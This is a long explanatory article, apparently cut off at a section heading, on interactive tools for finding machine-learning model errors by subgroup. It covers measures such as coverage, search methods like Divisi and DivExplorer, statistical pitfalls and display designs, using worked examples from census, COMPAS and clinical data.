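# Interactive tools for exploring model errors by subgroup, and whether they help their users

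## What these tools show and what they are meant to achieve

Interactive error-analysis tools let a person split a dataset into subgroups and compare how often a machine-learning model is wrong in each. The model learns a pattern from past cases, such as loan applications or chest X-rays, and applies it to new ones. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of test cases it gets right. But a model with high overall accuracy can still fail often for particular kinds of people, images or texts. The tools are meant to help users find these failures, and their designers hope that users who see the failures will understand the model better, trust it to the right degree and fix it.

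### How an average hides a failure

Census Income is a public dataset of 48,842 people, with 12 facts about each, such as age, education and marital status. In *Divisi*, Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) trained a model on it to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The model was wrong about 11.6% of people in the data they set aside for evaluation. Their tool, Divisi, searches for subgroups with unusual error rates. The top subgroup on its list was people who were married to a civilian and had no capital gains or losses (profits or losses from selling assets such as shares). These people make up 38% of the data, and the model was wrong about 25.3% of them.

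The 11.6% gives no hint of this. Take 1,000 people, of whom the model gets 116 wrong. The married group has 380 members, and 25.3% of 380 is about 96 errors. That leaves 20 errors for the other 620 people, an error rate of roughly 3%. The married group therefore holds about 83% of all the errors:

0.38 × 25.3 / 11.6 ≈ 0.83

The model is right about 75% of the time inside the group and about 97% of the time outside it, so the average overstates its accuracy for people in the group and understates it for everyone else.

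The same arithmetic limits how much of the data a hidden failure can affect. Microsoft's *Error analysis on a model*, a training module for developers, gives the example of a model that is 89% accurate overall but fails 42% of the time in one region of the data. Errors make up 11% of all cases, so that region can hold at most 0.11 / 0.42, or 26%, of the data. Higher overall accuracy lowers this limit, but a model that is right 99% of the time could still fail on half of a group that makes up 2% of the data.

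This also happens outside census tables. In *InsightBoard*, Chen and Grant (2026) examined a model that detects objects in driving scenes and found substantial demographic and environmental disparities despite strong overall results.

An error rate shows where a model fails but not why. The married group may be harder to predict because its incomes are more mixed, or because the dataset lacks some fact that would separate the high earners from the rest. The 25.3% error rate is consistent with both explanations, which call for different remedies.

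### The basic measures

A subgroup is a part of the data that shares a description, such as "married, no capital gains or losses". Some papers call it a slice, and Microsoft calls it a cohort. The description usually combines values of predictor variables (many papers say "features"), which are the inputs the model uses to make its prediction. It can also use facts the model never receives. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing performance across subgroups, works from a table of predictions, true answers and any further information about each case, without access to the model. A tool can calculate an error rate only from cases whose true answers were recorded.

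The error rate of a subgroup is the share of its cases that the model gets wrong. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall inside the subgroup. Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models*, the documentation for its error-analysis tool, pairs the two measures. This is useful because a high value of either one is easy to get alone. A group of one misjudged person has an error rate of 100% but almost no coverage, while the whole dataset has complete coverage but only the overall error rate. Coverage equals the group's share of the data multiplied by its error rate and divided by the overall error rate.

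The performance gap is accuracy on all the data minus accuracy on the subgroup. For the married group it is 88.4 − 74.7, or 13.7 percentage points. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) counts a user's claim about a failing group as correct if this gap exceeds a threshold that the researcher picks, for example 20 points. With a 20-point threshold, the claim "the model underperforms on married people with no capital gains or losses" would be false, although the group accounts for five-sixths of the errors.

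The oddity arises because the performance gap compares a group with the overall average, which includes the group's own errors. The larger the group, the more its errors lower that average. The married group is about 22 points worse than everyone else, but its performance gap is only 62% of that difference, or 13.7 points, because 62% of the data lies outside the group. A gap of 13.7 points is therefore more serious in a group this large than in a small one.

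### Equal error rates, opposite errors

A yes-or-no prediction can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a "yes" when the truth is "no", and the false positive rate is the share of actual "no" cases that the model predicts as "yes". A false negative is the reverse, and the false negative rate is the share of actual "yes" cases that the model predicts as "no". The ordinary error rate counts both kinds of mistake, so it can be the same for two groups whose false positive and false negative rates are very different.

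Suppose that two hospitals use the same model to screen for cancer. Each tests 100 patients, 50 of whom are ill.

| | Ill, flagged | Ill, missed | Healthy, flagged | Healthy, cleared | Error rate | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 46 | 4 | 16 | 34 | 20% | 32% | 8% |
| Hospital B | 34 | 16 | 4 | 46 | 20% | 8% | 32% |

A chart of error rates would show bars of the same height for hospitals A and B, even though the model mostly alarms healthy people at A and mostly sends ill people home at B. In *The What-If Tool*, Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) give the same warning about subgroups with high accuracy. They add that the two mistakes are seldom equally serious, since in screening a false alarm may be preferable to a missed cancer.

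In one well-known real case, two groups had similar overall error rates but different kinds of error. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what they did over the following two years. If a medium or high score counts as a prediction of re-offending, the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* give error rates of about 36% for black defendants and 33% for white defendants. Among people who did not re-offend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among people who did, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score.

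*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a data-processing mistake that had inflated the overall re-offending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake had little effect on the false positive rate, false negative rate or accuracy, so the contrast between the two groups still holds.

### From single examples to subgroups

Early tools focused on single cases. *ModelTracker* (Amershi, Chickering and colleagues, 2015) displayed individual examples and let developers open an error directly. Attention then moved to groups, helped by a 2018 finding that commercial face-analysis systems were markedly less accurate for women with darker skin. Two tools from 2019 reflect that concern: FairVis, for finding bias in groups that combine several traits, and Google's What-If Tool, which also lets users edit a case and see how the prediction changes. The technology news site Synced (February 2021)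 described Microsoft's Error Analysis toolkit, which automatically splits the data to separate errors from successes. By 2025, Divisi had brought fast subgroup search to computational notebooks, the documents combining code and results in which many data scientists work. The same ideas have since spread to related tasks. Chen and Grant's 2026 tool tracks subgroup disparities while a model is still training, and *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) applies user-defined subgroups to the leaderboards that rank language models. According to *Visualization of Machine Learning Models through Their Spatial and Temporal Listeners* (2026), a review of 128 papers on visualizing models, most of this work is still meant for judging performance.

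### Who uses them

The developer builds the model and can change its data, settings or design. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Mitigations and Tracker* gives "Where are most errors concentrated?" as the developer's first question, followed by how those errors map to problems in the data or the model. Coverage matters most to the developer. In the Census Income example, halving the error rate of the married group would remove about 41% of all the model's mistakes, compared with about 9% for halving everyone else's.

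A domain expert, such as a nurse, knows what the variables mean but may know little about machine learning. In the *EXMOS* study (2024), healthcare workers examined and edited the training data of a model that predicts diabetes. One of them noticed too many zero values and suspected a system fault rather than a fact about the patients. That suspicion drew on knowledge of patients and measurements that a developer may not have.

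A judge with a risk score, a doctor with one patient, or the patient acts on a single prediction and wants to know whether to believe it. A map of errors across 48,842 records is of little use to them. Subgroup error rates help up to a point. From these rates, a user of the income model can learn that its predictions are wrong one time in four for married people with no capital gains or losses and one time in thirty for everyone else, but not whether a particular prediction is wrong.

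These are tasks more than types of people. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object to inferring people's needs from their role or level of expertise. A doctor and a patient both count as "consumers" of a diagnostic model, yet they bring different knowledge to it and need different explanations. An auditor may want the case-by-case detail that designers reserve for developers. A physician is a domain expert who also acts on individual predictions.

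Wexler and colleagues originally expected journalists, activists and civil-society groups to use the What-If Tool. But the tool requires a trained model and a dataset, and its audience turned out to be computer science students, data scientists, product managers and other people with some experience of machine learning. The intended audience for such tools has since broadened again. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 184 papers on visual tools for machine learning from 2016 to 2025. Developers were the dominant audience in the early years, but end users became steadily more prominent from 2021 onward. They are a main audience in nearly half of the most recent papers on models already in use.

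### Understanding, trust and correction

Papers on these tools list three intended benefits, often in the same sentence: understanding, trust and correction. A tool may provide one without the others, and researchers measure them differently. Understanding, or comprehension, is how well a user can say what the model predicts and why, scored against known answers. Trust is a user's stated belief that the model is accurate, together with a willingness to rely on it. A correction is a change that someone makes to the data, the model or its use because of an observed failure.

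*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) reports studies in which 818 non-experts looked at charts explaining individual loan decisions by biased models. Participants who understood the models better trusted them less, largely because they had noticed the bias. The charts did not show subgroups, but the same reasoning applies to them. Someone who learns that a model is wrong about a quarter of married people has a good reason to rely on it less for that group. A designer who treated the drop in trust as a defect of the chart would be trying to undo what users had learned from it.

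Trust can also rise without evidence that people have learned anything. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (*Can AI Help Explain AI?*, 2026) showed 128 people charts of how models reach their predictions, with and without an explanation written by a language model. With the text, participants rated their understanding 0.35 points higher and their trust 0.26 points higher on five-point scales. The experiment did not test whether they could correctly say what a model would do, and fluent text alone might make people feel they understand.

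Users can also correct a model without understanding it well. In the *EXMOS* study, about 89% of the participants who saw displays of both the training data and what the model uses raised the model's accuracy, against 59% of those who saw only the data display and 40% of those who saw only the model display. Scores for understanding and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. A user can remove some extreme values, retrain the model, see the accuracy go up and keep the change without knowing why it worked. One participant said that the accuracy was higher but the reason was unclear.

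A user may also understand a failure and still be unable to fix it, because the data needed may not exist or the tool may not let users change anything. Of the papers that Xing and colleagues surveyed, 60.3% report that users took concrete action within the tool and 12.5% report action outside it. Another 12% only envision what users might do, and 15.2% report no action at all. The 60.3% includes changes whether or not they were improvements. In the controlled experiment on ModelTracker, participants preferred the new tool to traditional ones "without a loss in model performance", but this does not show that the tool led to better models.

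Users may also try to correct a failure that doesn't exist. Johnson and colleagues imagine a company whose staff conclude, from a batch of misread photographs, that its self-driving car misses stop signs in snow. If the model actually handles snow as well as other conditions, the company will waste money collecting snowy pictures, and the retraining may make the model worse for other groups. It is unknown whether users of Divisi would do better. Sivaraman and colleagues watched 13 data scientists use it for about an hour each, without comparing it to another tool, and they leave it to future work to show that what users discover with it leads to better models or a better understanding of the data.

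## Choosing subgroups and ruling out chance

Subgroups have to be chosen before a tool can compare their error rates. In tabular data, where each row is a case and each column a variable, the user can define the subgroups, an algorithm can propose them, or the two can take turns.

Users who define the groups themselves can apply knowledge that isn't in the data. Their lists are also short, so few groups will look bad by chance. But people tend to check the groups they already suspect. Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed specialists while designing Divisi, and one of them had faced thousands of diagnosis codes in a medical records project and kept the ones with well-known disparities. That choice suits a study of known disparities, but it can't reveal new ones.

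An algorithm can check combinations that nobody would think of, but it can only combine the columns in the table. It also usually needs numbers divided into ranges first, so the result depends on where the ranges begin and end. *Looking for Trouble* (2021), by Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, who built the search tool DivExplorer, gives an example from the COMPAS data, where the false positive rate is above average for defendants with more than three earlier offences and higher still for those with more than seven. A single "more than three" range obscures this difference. Finer ranges never hide a gap completely, because the rate for a wide range is a weighted average of the rates for its parts, so at least one part must be at least as far from the overall rate as the whole is. But finer ranges also make the groups smaller, and small groups produce more false alarms.

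When the algorithm and the user take turns, the algorithm suggests candidate groups and the user narrows, edits or rejects them. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) describes a similar process, in which automatic search produces hypotheses and the user defines groups to test them. For text, the algorithm in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) works from a limited number of examples with group labels. Taking turns still can't reveal a group that the data's columns don't describe. It also makes false alarms harder to count, because every edit the user tries is another comparison.

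All three approaches work best with cases the model did not see in training. Deep-learning models often fit their training data almost perfectly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out that their mistakes on that data are therefore a poor guide to how they will do on new cases.

### Error trees

Microsoft's Error Analysis uses a decision tree to find subgroups, according to the review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025). A tool from the software company Dataiku does the same, and Dataiku's *Model error analysis* describes how. The tool runs the model on test cases with known answers and marks each prediction right or wrong. It then trains a second model, the tree, to predict that mark from the variables. The tree first splits all the cases on the single condition, such as "married or not", that best separates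 wrong predictions from right ones. It then keeps splitting each resulting group in the same way.

Every node of the tree is a subgroup, described by the cuts leading to it. For each node, Dataiku displays the error rate, which it calls "local error", and the coverage, which it calls "fraction of total error". If the model predicts a number, such as a price, Dataiku calculates a threshold from the data and counts a prediction as wrong when it misses by more than that.

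A tree is quick to build and easy to read while it is small, but it puts each case in exactly one final group, so its final groups cannot include two problem groups that overlap. In *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) tried a tree on the Census Income data. Its first group was the 14,065 people married to a civilian, and every later group had to come from the remaining people. The next four groups each took at least four conditions to describe and had 7, 855, 5 and 101 members, and a group of five people is of little use to a developer, whatever its error rate.

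### Searching through the rules

The alternative is to test rules one at a time and let them overlap. Slice Finder, the tool that Chung and colleagues built, begins with every rule that has a single condition, such as "married" or "aged 20 to 29". For each one it calculates an effect size:

effect size = √2 × (average loss inside the group − average loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

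Loss is a score for how bad a prediction is. Unlike a count of errors, it penalizes a confident mistake more than a hesitant one. An effect size of 1 means that the average loss inside the group differs from the average loss outside it by one standard deviation. Slice Finder reports a group if its effect size reaches the user's threshold, for example 0.4, and it passes a significance test. If a group fails, Slice Finder adds one more condition to it and tests the resulting groups the same way, until it has found as many groups as the user requested. It never extends a group it has already reported, since the extension would be smaller and harder to read.

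The difficulty is the number of rules. With 100 variables that each have two values, there are 200 rules with one condition, 19,800 with two and 1,293,600 with three:

100 × 2 + 4,950 × 4 + 161,700 × 8 = 1,313,600

There are 4,950 ways to pick two variables out of 100 and 161,700 ways to pick three. Each pair has four combinations of values, and each set of three has eight. Allowing a fourth condition raises the total number of subgroups past 64 million.

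Shortcuts can reduce the computing time needed to search for problem groups. *AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan, 2022), which describes a search system developed at Google, reports 63,861 candidate groups with up to three conditions in a census dataset. Skipping the extensions of groups already found cut this to 29,079 and roughly halved the computing time. Prioritizing extensions of the groups closest to statistical significance cut the time to an eighth of the original, and the system still found about as many problem groups.

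### Frequent combinations

Skipping the extensions of a bad group has a cost, which Pastor and colleagues demonstrate with artificial data. They generated 50,000 rows with ten variables, each 0 or 1 at random, and trained a classifier to answer "yes" whenever the variables *a*, *b* and *c* were equal. They then reversed the true answer for half of those rows. If the classifier had learned the original rule perfectly, its error rates would be:

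| Group | Share of the data | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 12.5% |
| *a* = 1 | 50% | 12.5% |
| *a* = *b* = 1 | 25% | 25% |
| *a* = *b* = *c* = 1 | 12.5% | 50% |

The pattern is the same for zeros. No single variable shows anything unusual. With its default settings, Slice Finder reported the six pairs, such as *a* = *b* = 1, and stopped before it reached the two triples that contain all the errors. It found the triples only after the researchers raised the effect-size threshold to 1.65. A decision tree would also be poorly suited to finding them, because no first split separates the errors from the successes.

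DivExplorer discards groups only for being too small. Adding a condition can never make a group larger, so if widowed professionals make up less than 1% of the data, the algorithm can skip every narrower group within them without missing any group above 1%. It can't rule out groups by error rate in the same way, because an extra condition can raise or lower the rate. For every group that remains, DivExplorer computes the divergence, which is the group's rate minus the overall rate. The user can choose which rate to compare, so the tool can search separately for false positives and false negatives.

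With a 1% minimum, the search took under 20 seconds on five of the six datasets tested. It took up to 150 seconds on the sixth, which had 21 variables but only 1,000 people, so a group could be as small as ten.

A complete search produces a long list of groups. On the census data, with a minimum group size of 5%, DivExplorer returned 4,534 groups for the false positive rate. Many differed from another group only by an added condition that barely changed the rate. The tool can drop a group if removing one of its conditions changes the divergence by no more than a set threshold, and a threshold of 5 percentage points left 40 groups. Before pruning, the top group was white married professionals with no capital gains, whose false positive rate was 47 points above average. After pruning, it was married professionals, at 43 points above average.

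Pastor and colleagues also tested whether the output helps people. They altered the COMPAS training data so that everyone over 45 with a misdemeanour charge had re-offended, and trained a model on it. They then asked 35 computer science students to pick the five groups that the model's errors affected most. Among students given DivExplorer's output, 89% named the planted group or one of its two conditions, compared with 20% of those who saw only sample predictions and 37.5% of those who saw explanations of individual predictions. Most students given Slice Finder's output named only part of the group, because each condition alone looked bad enough to stop the search. Only about nine students saw each type of output, and the planted failure was exactly the kind DivExplorer is built to find. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a stopping rule can mislead readers than that DivExplorer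 would do better on real failures.

A search can also skip rules safely by calculating the best score that any extension could reach. Suppose a group contains ten errors and the minimum group size is 50. No extension can have an error rate above 10 / 50, or 20%, so the algorithm can ignore all of the group's extensions if its list is already full of groups with higher error rates. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) derives such limits for measures of how well a model ranks actual "yes" cases above "no" cases. Users of these tools normally have to pick one minimum size. *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* (2026) addresses how to find the best subgroups at every minimum size.

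### Sampling rows instead of listing rules

Divisi avoids the full search by starting from actual rows. By default it picks 100 rows at random and considers only rules that match at least one of them. A subgroup that holds a share *p* of the data contains at least one of *n* sampled rows with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A random sample of 100 rows has a 63% chance of including at least one row from a group that holds 1% of the data, and a 99% chance for a group that holds 5%. About 300 rows would raise the smaller group's chance to 95%. The calculation does not use the size of the dataset, so 100 rows work as well for a million cases as for ten thousand.

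Someone looking for errors can do better by sampling only from the rows that the model got wrong. The *p* in the formula is then the group's coverage, which is its share of all the errors. In the Census Income data, husbands with a vocational associate degree and no capital gains make up 1.6% of the people. The model is wrong about 31.6% of them, compared with 11.5% of people overall, so they account for about 4.4% of the errors. A sample of 100 ordinary rows has an 80% chance of including at least one of these husbands, and a sample of 100 errors has a 99% chance.

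For each sampled row, Divisi scores every one-condition rule that the row satisfies and keeps the best 50. It extends each of these with another condition that the row satisfies, keeps the best 50 results and extends them again, up to three conditions. It discards groups below a minimum size, by default 1% of the data. This method, called beam search, can miss a group if none of its shorter rules scores well. In the artificial data above, *a* = 1 would survive the first round because a row with ten variables satisfies only ten one-condition rules, and Divisi keeps up to 50. With 1,000 variables, *a* = 1 would make the top 50 only by chance.

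Divisi can rank the results by several formulas, which the user can weight and combine. Two of them are simply the error rate and coverage. A third is the interaction effect:

interaction effect = error rate of the subgroup / highest error rate among the groups left after dropping one or more of its conditions

The formula also includes the whole dataset, which is what remains when every condition is dropped. An interaction effect above 1 means that every condition in the rule helps raise the error rate. For *a* = *b* = *c* = 1, the effect is 50 / 25, or 2. For "married husbands", the effect cannot be much above 1, because nearly all husbands in the data are married, so the extra condition changes almost nothing. Other formulas favour short rules and groups of a preferred size.

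Divisi saves more time over a full search when there are more variables. A row with 100 variables satisfies 100 one-condition rules. With one ranking formula, Divisi then tests at most 50 × 99 rules with two conditions and 50 × 98 with three, or about 10,000 in all. For 100 rows, that makes about a million tests, compared with 1.3 million for a full search. With 2,000 two-valued variables, Divisi makes about 20 million tests, compared with more than 10 billion for a full search.

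Sivaraman and colleagues' timings fit this arithmetic. On the Census Income data, with 12 variables, and an airline survey, with 22, Divisi took about as long as a full search of the Slice Finder type. On about 211,000 Yelp reviews, with 2,000 variables for words, it was up to 100 times faster, and a search of the DivExplorer type needed too much memory to run. Divisi's recall, the share of the full search's top results that it also found, generally rose with the number of sampled rows and the minimum group size. Users with a small table therefore have little reason to accept an approximate answer, unless they want very small groups, which slow a full search down.

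Slice Finder can also work from a sample, but it then estimates each group's loss from the sample alone. On 1/128 of the census data, or about 230 people, its results scored 0.88 out of 1 for agreement with those from the full data. This works because the largest problem groups are big enough to show up even in a small sample. A group of 100 people would have only about one member in a sample of this size.

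### Groups that look bad by chance

Suppose a model is wrong 12% of the time for everyone, and the data are divided into 1,000 separate subgroups of 50 people. Each subgroup will contain six errors on average. The chance of 12 or more errors among 50 people is about 1.4%, so about 14 of the 1,000 subgroups will show an error rate of 24% or higher, twice the true rate. A tool that sorts subgroups by error rate will put these groups at the top. If each subgroup had 200 people, practically none would reach 24%, which is one reason for setting a minimum size.

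A confidence interval shows how imprecise a small group's error rate is. For 12 errors among 50 people, a rate of 24%, the 95% interval runs from about 14% to 37%. For the same rate in a group of 5,000, it runs from about 23% to 25%. Liu and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by recalculating each gap on random resamples of the data, and they criticize SliceLine, a fast search tool from 2021, for giving no such measure. But an interval doesn't account for how many groups the tool searched. In the example, the interval from 14% to 37% leaves out the true rate of 12%. About 5% of 95% intervals, or 50 in 1,000, miss the true value, and when groups are sorted by error rate, the user sees the intervals that are too high first.

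Corrections for multiple comparisons deal with this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more tests. Chung and colleagues calculate that if each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, eight independent tests have a 34% risk of at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 groups of 50 people, a group would need at least 17 errors, an error rate of 34%, to pass. Chance alone will almost never produce that many. But a group whose true error rate is 24% will pass only about 7% of the time, so the correction misses most real failures of that size.

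The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups that the tool reports, for example to 10%. Siegl and colleagues use a more cautious version that remains valid however much the groups overlap. Both Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg work best when the number of tests is known in advance, but users of an interactive tool can always ask for more groups. Slice Finder therefore uses a method called alpha-investing, which starts with an allowance for false alarms, uses some of it on each test and adds to it after each significant finding. Within each round of rules, Slice Finder tests the largest groups first because real findings are most likely there.

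Splitting the data is simpler. The algorithm searches for groups in one part, the discovery set, and the tool then calculates those groups' error rates on the other part, the evaluation set. If we draw 50 new people for each of the 14 groups that reached 24% by chance in the example, their average error rate falls back to about 12%, and the expected number that reach 24% again is 14 × 0.014, or about 0.2. A group with a true rate of 24% will still average about 24%.

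Divisi uses this method, and Sivaraman and colleagues prefer it to significance thresholds for open-ended exploration with several measures. However, when a user re-sorts the list, Divisi ranks the groups by their scores on the evaluation set, so the top group may again rank first partly by chance. The risk is smaller than before because the list is far shorter than the set of all possible rules. Siegl and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiments by dividing each dataset into four parts: one to train the model, one to search for groups, one to test them and one to measure the results. The drawback is that each part has only a quarter of the cases.

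Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, measured how well such checks work together on three evaluations of a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with 115 to 160 questions each. They shuffled the errors among the questions 50,000 times, so that any pattern a method reported had to be a false alarm. Benjamini–Hochberg alone reported at least one pattern in 5% to 7% of the shuffles. Requiring the pattern to reappear in held-out questions reduced this to about 1.5%. Their own method, JANUS, compares each real property of the questions with randomly shuffled copies. It gave more false alarms, in up to 23% of shuffles before the held-out check and 8.5% after it.

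With so few questions, JANUS also missed most real failures. In simulated data where one property raised the error rate by 15 points, it confirmed that property less than 10% of the time. The difference had to reach 36 to 47 points, depending on the evaluation, before JANUS confirmed it in 80% of the simulations. On two public benchmarks, SliceLine found groups with high error rates, but none of the properties that the researchers chose passed JANUS or any of the standard tests. At these sample sizes, real gaps of 15 points or more could still exist, so finding no confirmed properties is weak evidence that a model performs equally well on all groups.

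### Real gaps with the wrong description

A subgroup can pass every one of these checks and still mislead the user about the cause. Suppose a model is wrong about 30% of self-employed people and 10% of employees, whatever their age, and that 60% of people over 60 are self-employed, compared with 10% of younger people. The error rate is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10, or 22%, for people over 60, and 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 10, or 12%, for younger people. With enough data, the confidence intervals are narrow, the gap stays significant after any correction for multiple comparisons, and it appears again in the evaluation set. The gap is real, but it exists only because more of the older people are self-employed, so collecting more data on older employees would not fix it.

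The checks fail here because they address only random error. The link between age and self-employment is stable in the population, so it appears in both halves of a split dataset. Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge that two variables can be so closely correlated that selecting on one amounts to selecting on both.

Slice Finder's top three groups in the census data were married people (14,065), husbands (12,463) and wives (1,406). The husbands and wives total 13,869, so together they are nearly the same people as the married group. A user could read the three groups as separate findings, and the list doesn't show whether marriage, the role in the household or something else that married people share makes their incomes hard to predict.

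A rule that combines conditions can include one associated with fewer errors. In one of their evaluations, Repantis and colleagues asked the language model to find a code by looking things up across several tables. It failed on 65% of the 80 questions that needed a long chain of lookups and on 7.5% of the other 80. Six patterns passed both the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and the held-out check, and five of them involved long chains. One was "long chain and flattened table formatting", with an error rate of 57.5% against 29.2% for all other questions. From these figures, the error rate for long chains without flattened formatting works out to 72.5%. Within the long-chain questions, then, the model did slightly better with the flattened format, if there was any difference, although the rule seems to link that format to more errors.

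Divisi's interaction effect would catch this case because the score is at most 57.5 / 65, or 0.88, which is below 1. It would not catch the example of age and self-employment if the rule said only "over 60", because the gap between that group and the whole dataset is real and the rule has no other condition to drop. DivExplorer instead divides a group's divergence among its conditions using Shapley values, which average how much each condition adds over every possible order of adding them. If two conditions always occur together, each receives half the credit, even if only one of them matters.

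A user who suspects that one variable is standing in for another can compare people who differ in one but not the other. In the example, self-employed people over 60 and under 60 both have an error rate of 30%, so age doesn't explain the errors. The comparison requires a column for self-employment and enough people in each of the four combinations. If two variables always vary together in the data, more cases of the same kind won't help, and someone has to find or collect cases in which they differ.

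## Displaying performance across many subgroups

A subgroup search can return from a few problem groups to more than a hundred, depending on its settings. A user deciding what to fix needs to compare the groups' sizes and error rates and see which people appear in more than one group. No single chart does all of this well, so designers have built several kinds, and some tools combine two or three.

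### The sortable table

Divisi's main display is a table with one subgroup per row. Each row shows the rule that defines the subgroup, such as "married, no capital gains or losses", and small charts of measures such as its size and error rate. The user sorts the rows to find the subgroups on which the model performs worst. Because the rules are written out, the user can also spot variables that appear in many of them.

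A table is much worse at showing how groups relate to each other. "Married" and "husband" would have separate rows even though they contain many of the same people, and adding their coverage would count the shared errors twice. The married group at the top of Divisi's list contains about 83% of the errors, so any other group can add at most about 17 percentage points, however high its own coverage, and its row doesn't show how much it adds.

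### The strip plot

*FairVis* (Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues, 2019) instead places all the subgroups on a common scale. The tool draws one strip for each measure, such as accuracy or false positive rate, and marks each subgroup's value with a short line, along with the average for the whole dataset. The user ticks variables, such as race and sex, and the tool creates a subgroup for every combination of their values. Pointing at a subgroup highlights it in every strip, and clicking pins it for comparison with others.

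The strip plot shows how far a group is from the rest, and on which measures. In the COMPAS data, accuracy is very similar for black men and white men, so a table sorted by accuracy would give the user no reason to look at black men. But their false positive rate is 43%, the highest of any combination of race and sex, against an average of about 29%.

The strips can also seem to contradict each other. On the Census Income data, a neural network with 85% accuracy was almost 10 points more accurate for women than for men, but had higher precision and recall for men. Precision is the share of "yes" predictions that are right, and recall is the share of actual "yes" cases that the model finds. Cabrera and colleagues explain that such results can arise when most of the true answers in a group are "no". If 95% are "no", a model that always answers "no" is 95% accurate but finds none of the "yes"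 cases. FairVis therefore also charts the mix of true answers in the two groups the user is comparing.

Strips become crowded as the number of groups grows. The Census Income data have five categories of race, two of sex, seven of marital status and six of household relationship, so ticking all four variables could produce 420 marks per strip. Every mark looks the same, whatever the size of its group. Accuracy for the combinations of race and sex in the COMPAS data ranges from about 50% to 100%, but accuracy for a group of two people can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. FairVis has a slider that hides small groups, which makes the strip less crowded but may also hide the minorities that an auditor most wants to check. The slider doesn't show how uncertain the remaining rates are.

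One of Cabrera and colleagues' examples has this problem. Their imagined user starts from a group made up mainly of wives, with an accuracy of about 71%, and looks for similar groups. The least accurate of these consists of 44 married women whose household relationship is "own child". The user suspects that the group's small size and lopsided incomes explain the low accuracy, since fewer than 20% of its true answers are "yes". But a model that always answered "no" would be right about more than 80% of these women, so the lopsidedness can't explain low accuracy by itself. Chance might explain it, since the 95% interval for an observed accuracy of 70% among 44 people runs from about 56% to 82%.

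*FairVis* describes imagined sessions like this one and includes no study with users. *Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools* (2024) says the tool suits practitioners who already understand where bias might emerge. For users without that knowledge, FairVis suggests groups by clustering similar people and listing each cluster's most common values. One COMPAS cluster of 249 people, mostly white women charged with a felony, had a false positive rate of 39%, but the rate for all white women charged with a felony may differ.

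### A scatter plot with a movable threshold

Cabrera and colleagues considered plotting the measures against each other in pairs, but decided against it. All the measures are calculated from the same four counts of right and wrong answers, so many of the patterns would only reflect that shared arithmetic. *RMExplorer* (Kwon, Kartoun and colleagues, 2022) does use scatter plots, for models that estimate a patient's risk of disease. The user defines subgroups of patients, for example by income, and the tool plots each subgroup as a point on two measures. One plot shows how well the model ranks patients by risk and how well its estimates match the disease rates that followed. To compare models, the tool replaces each point with a polygon that has one corner per model. The polygons are readable with three models and five subgroups, but Kwon and colleagues say the design needs improvement for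 more subgroups.

A slider sets the estimated risk above which a patient counts as high-risk, and moving it updates the plots. Kwon and colleagues tried the tool on three models that estimate the risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, using records from 445,329 people in the UK Biobank health study. At the usual threshold of 5% risk over five years, the model EHR-AF flagged a smaller share of the women who developed the condition than of the men who did, in all five income groups. At 8%, it flagged at least as large a share of the women as of the men in four of the five groups.

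The gap closed because, among patients with the condition, the share of men EHR-AF flagged fell further than the share of women. EHR-AF flagged no additional women, since raising a threshold can never make a model flag more patients. The plot shows only the difference between the two shares, so a user who relied on it could mistake the smaller gap for an improvement for women.

The same change had no visible effect on another model, C2HEST. This model gives patients whole points for conditions such as high blood pressure, so it can produce only a few different risk estimates. Under the formula in *RMExplorer*, one point corresponds to a five-year risk of about 4.6% and two points to about 12.1%. No patient's estimate falls between 5% and 8%, so moving the threshold from one to the other reclassifies nobody.

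The researchers did this analysis themselves, and five of them were heart disease specialists. It shows what experts can do with a tool they designed, but the researchers did not test whether other clinicians could do the same.

### The map of overlap and coverage

Divisi's Subgroup Map is meant to show whether two subgroups contain the same people and which errors no subgroup on the map covers, neither of which its table can show. The map uses t-SNE, a standard method, to place similar cases near each other in two dimensions. It merges close neighbours into one bubble if they have the same outcome and belong to the same subgroups. Larger bubbles contain more cases, and filled bubbles are errors. When the user drags a subgroup onto the map, its bubbles get a coloured border, and a bubble that belongs to two subgroups gets a border in two colours. A side panel gives the size and error rate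 of each combination of subgroups.

Fitting a dozen variables into two dimensions distorts distances on the map, as Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge, so cases that look far apart may be alike. The borders also become impractical with many subgroups, because three subgroups can produce seven combinations of membership, five can produce 31, and ten can produce 1,023.

Early versions of Divisi used Venn diagrams or UpSet plots, which list each combination of sets with its size. Data scientists who gave feedback on these versions preferred a map, but people might still read overlaps more accurately from an UpSet plot, which gives their sizes as numbers.

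### Linked nodes

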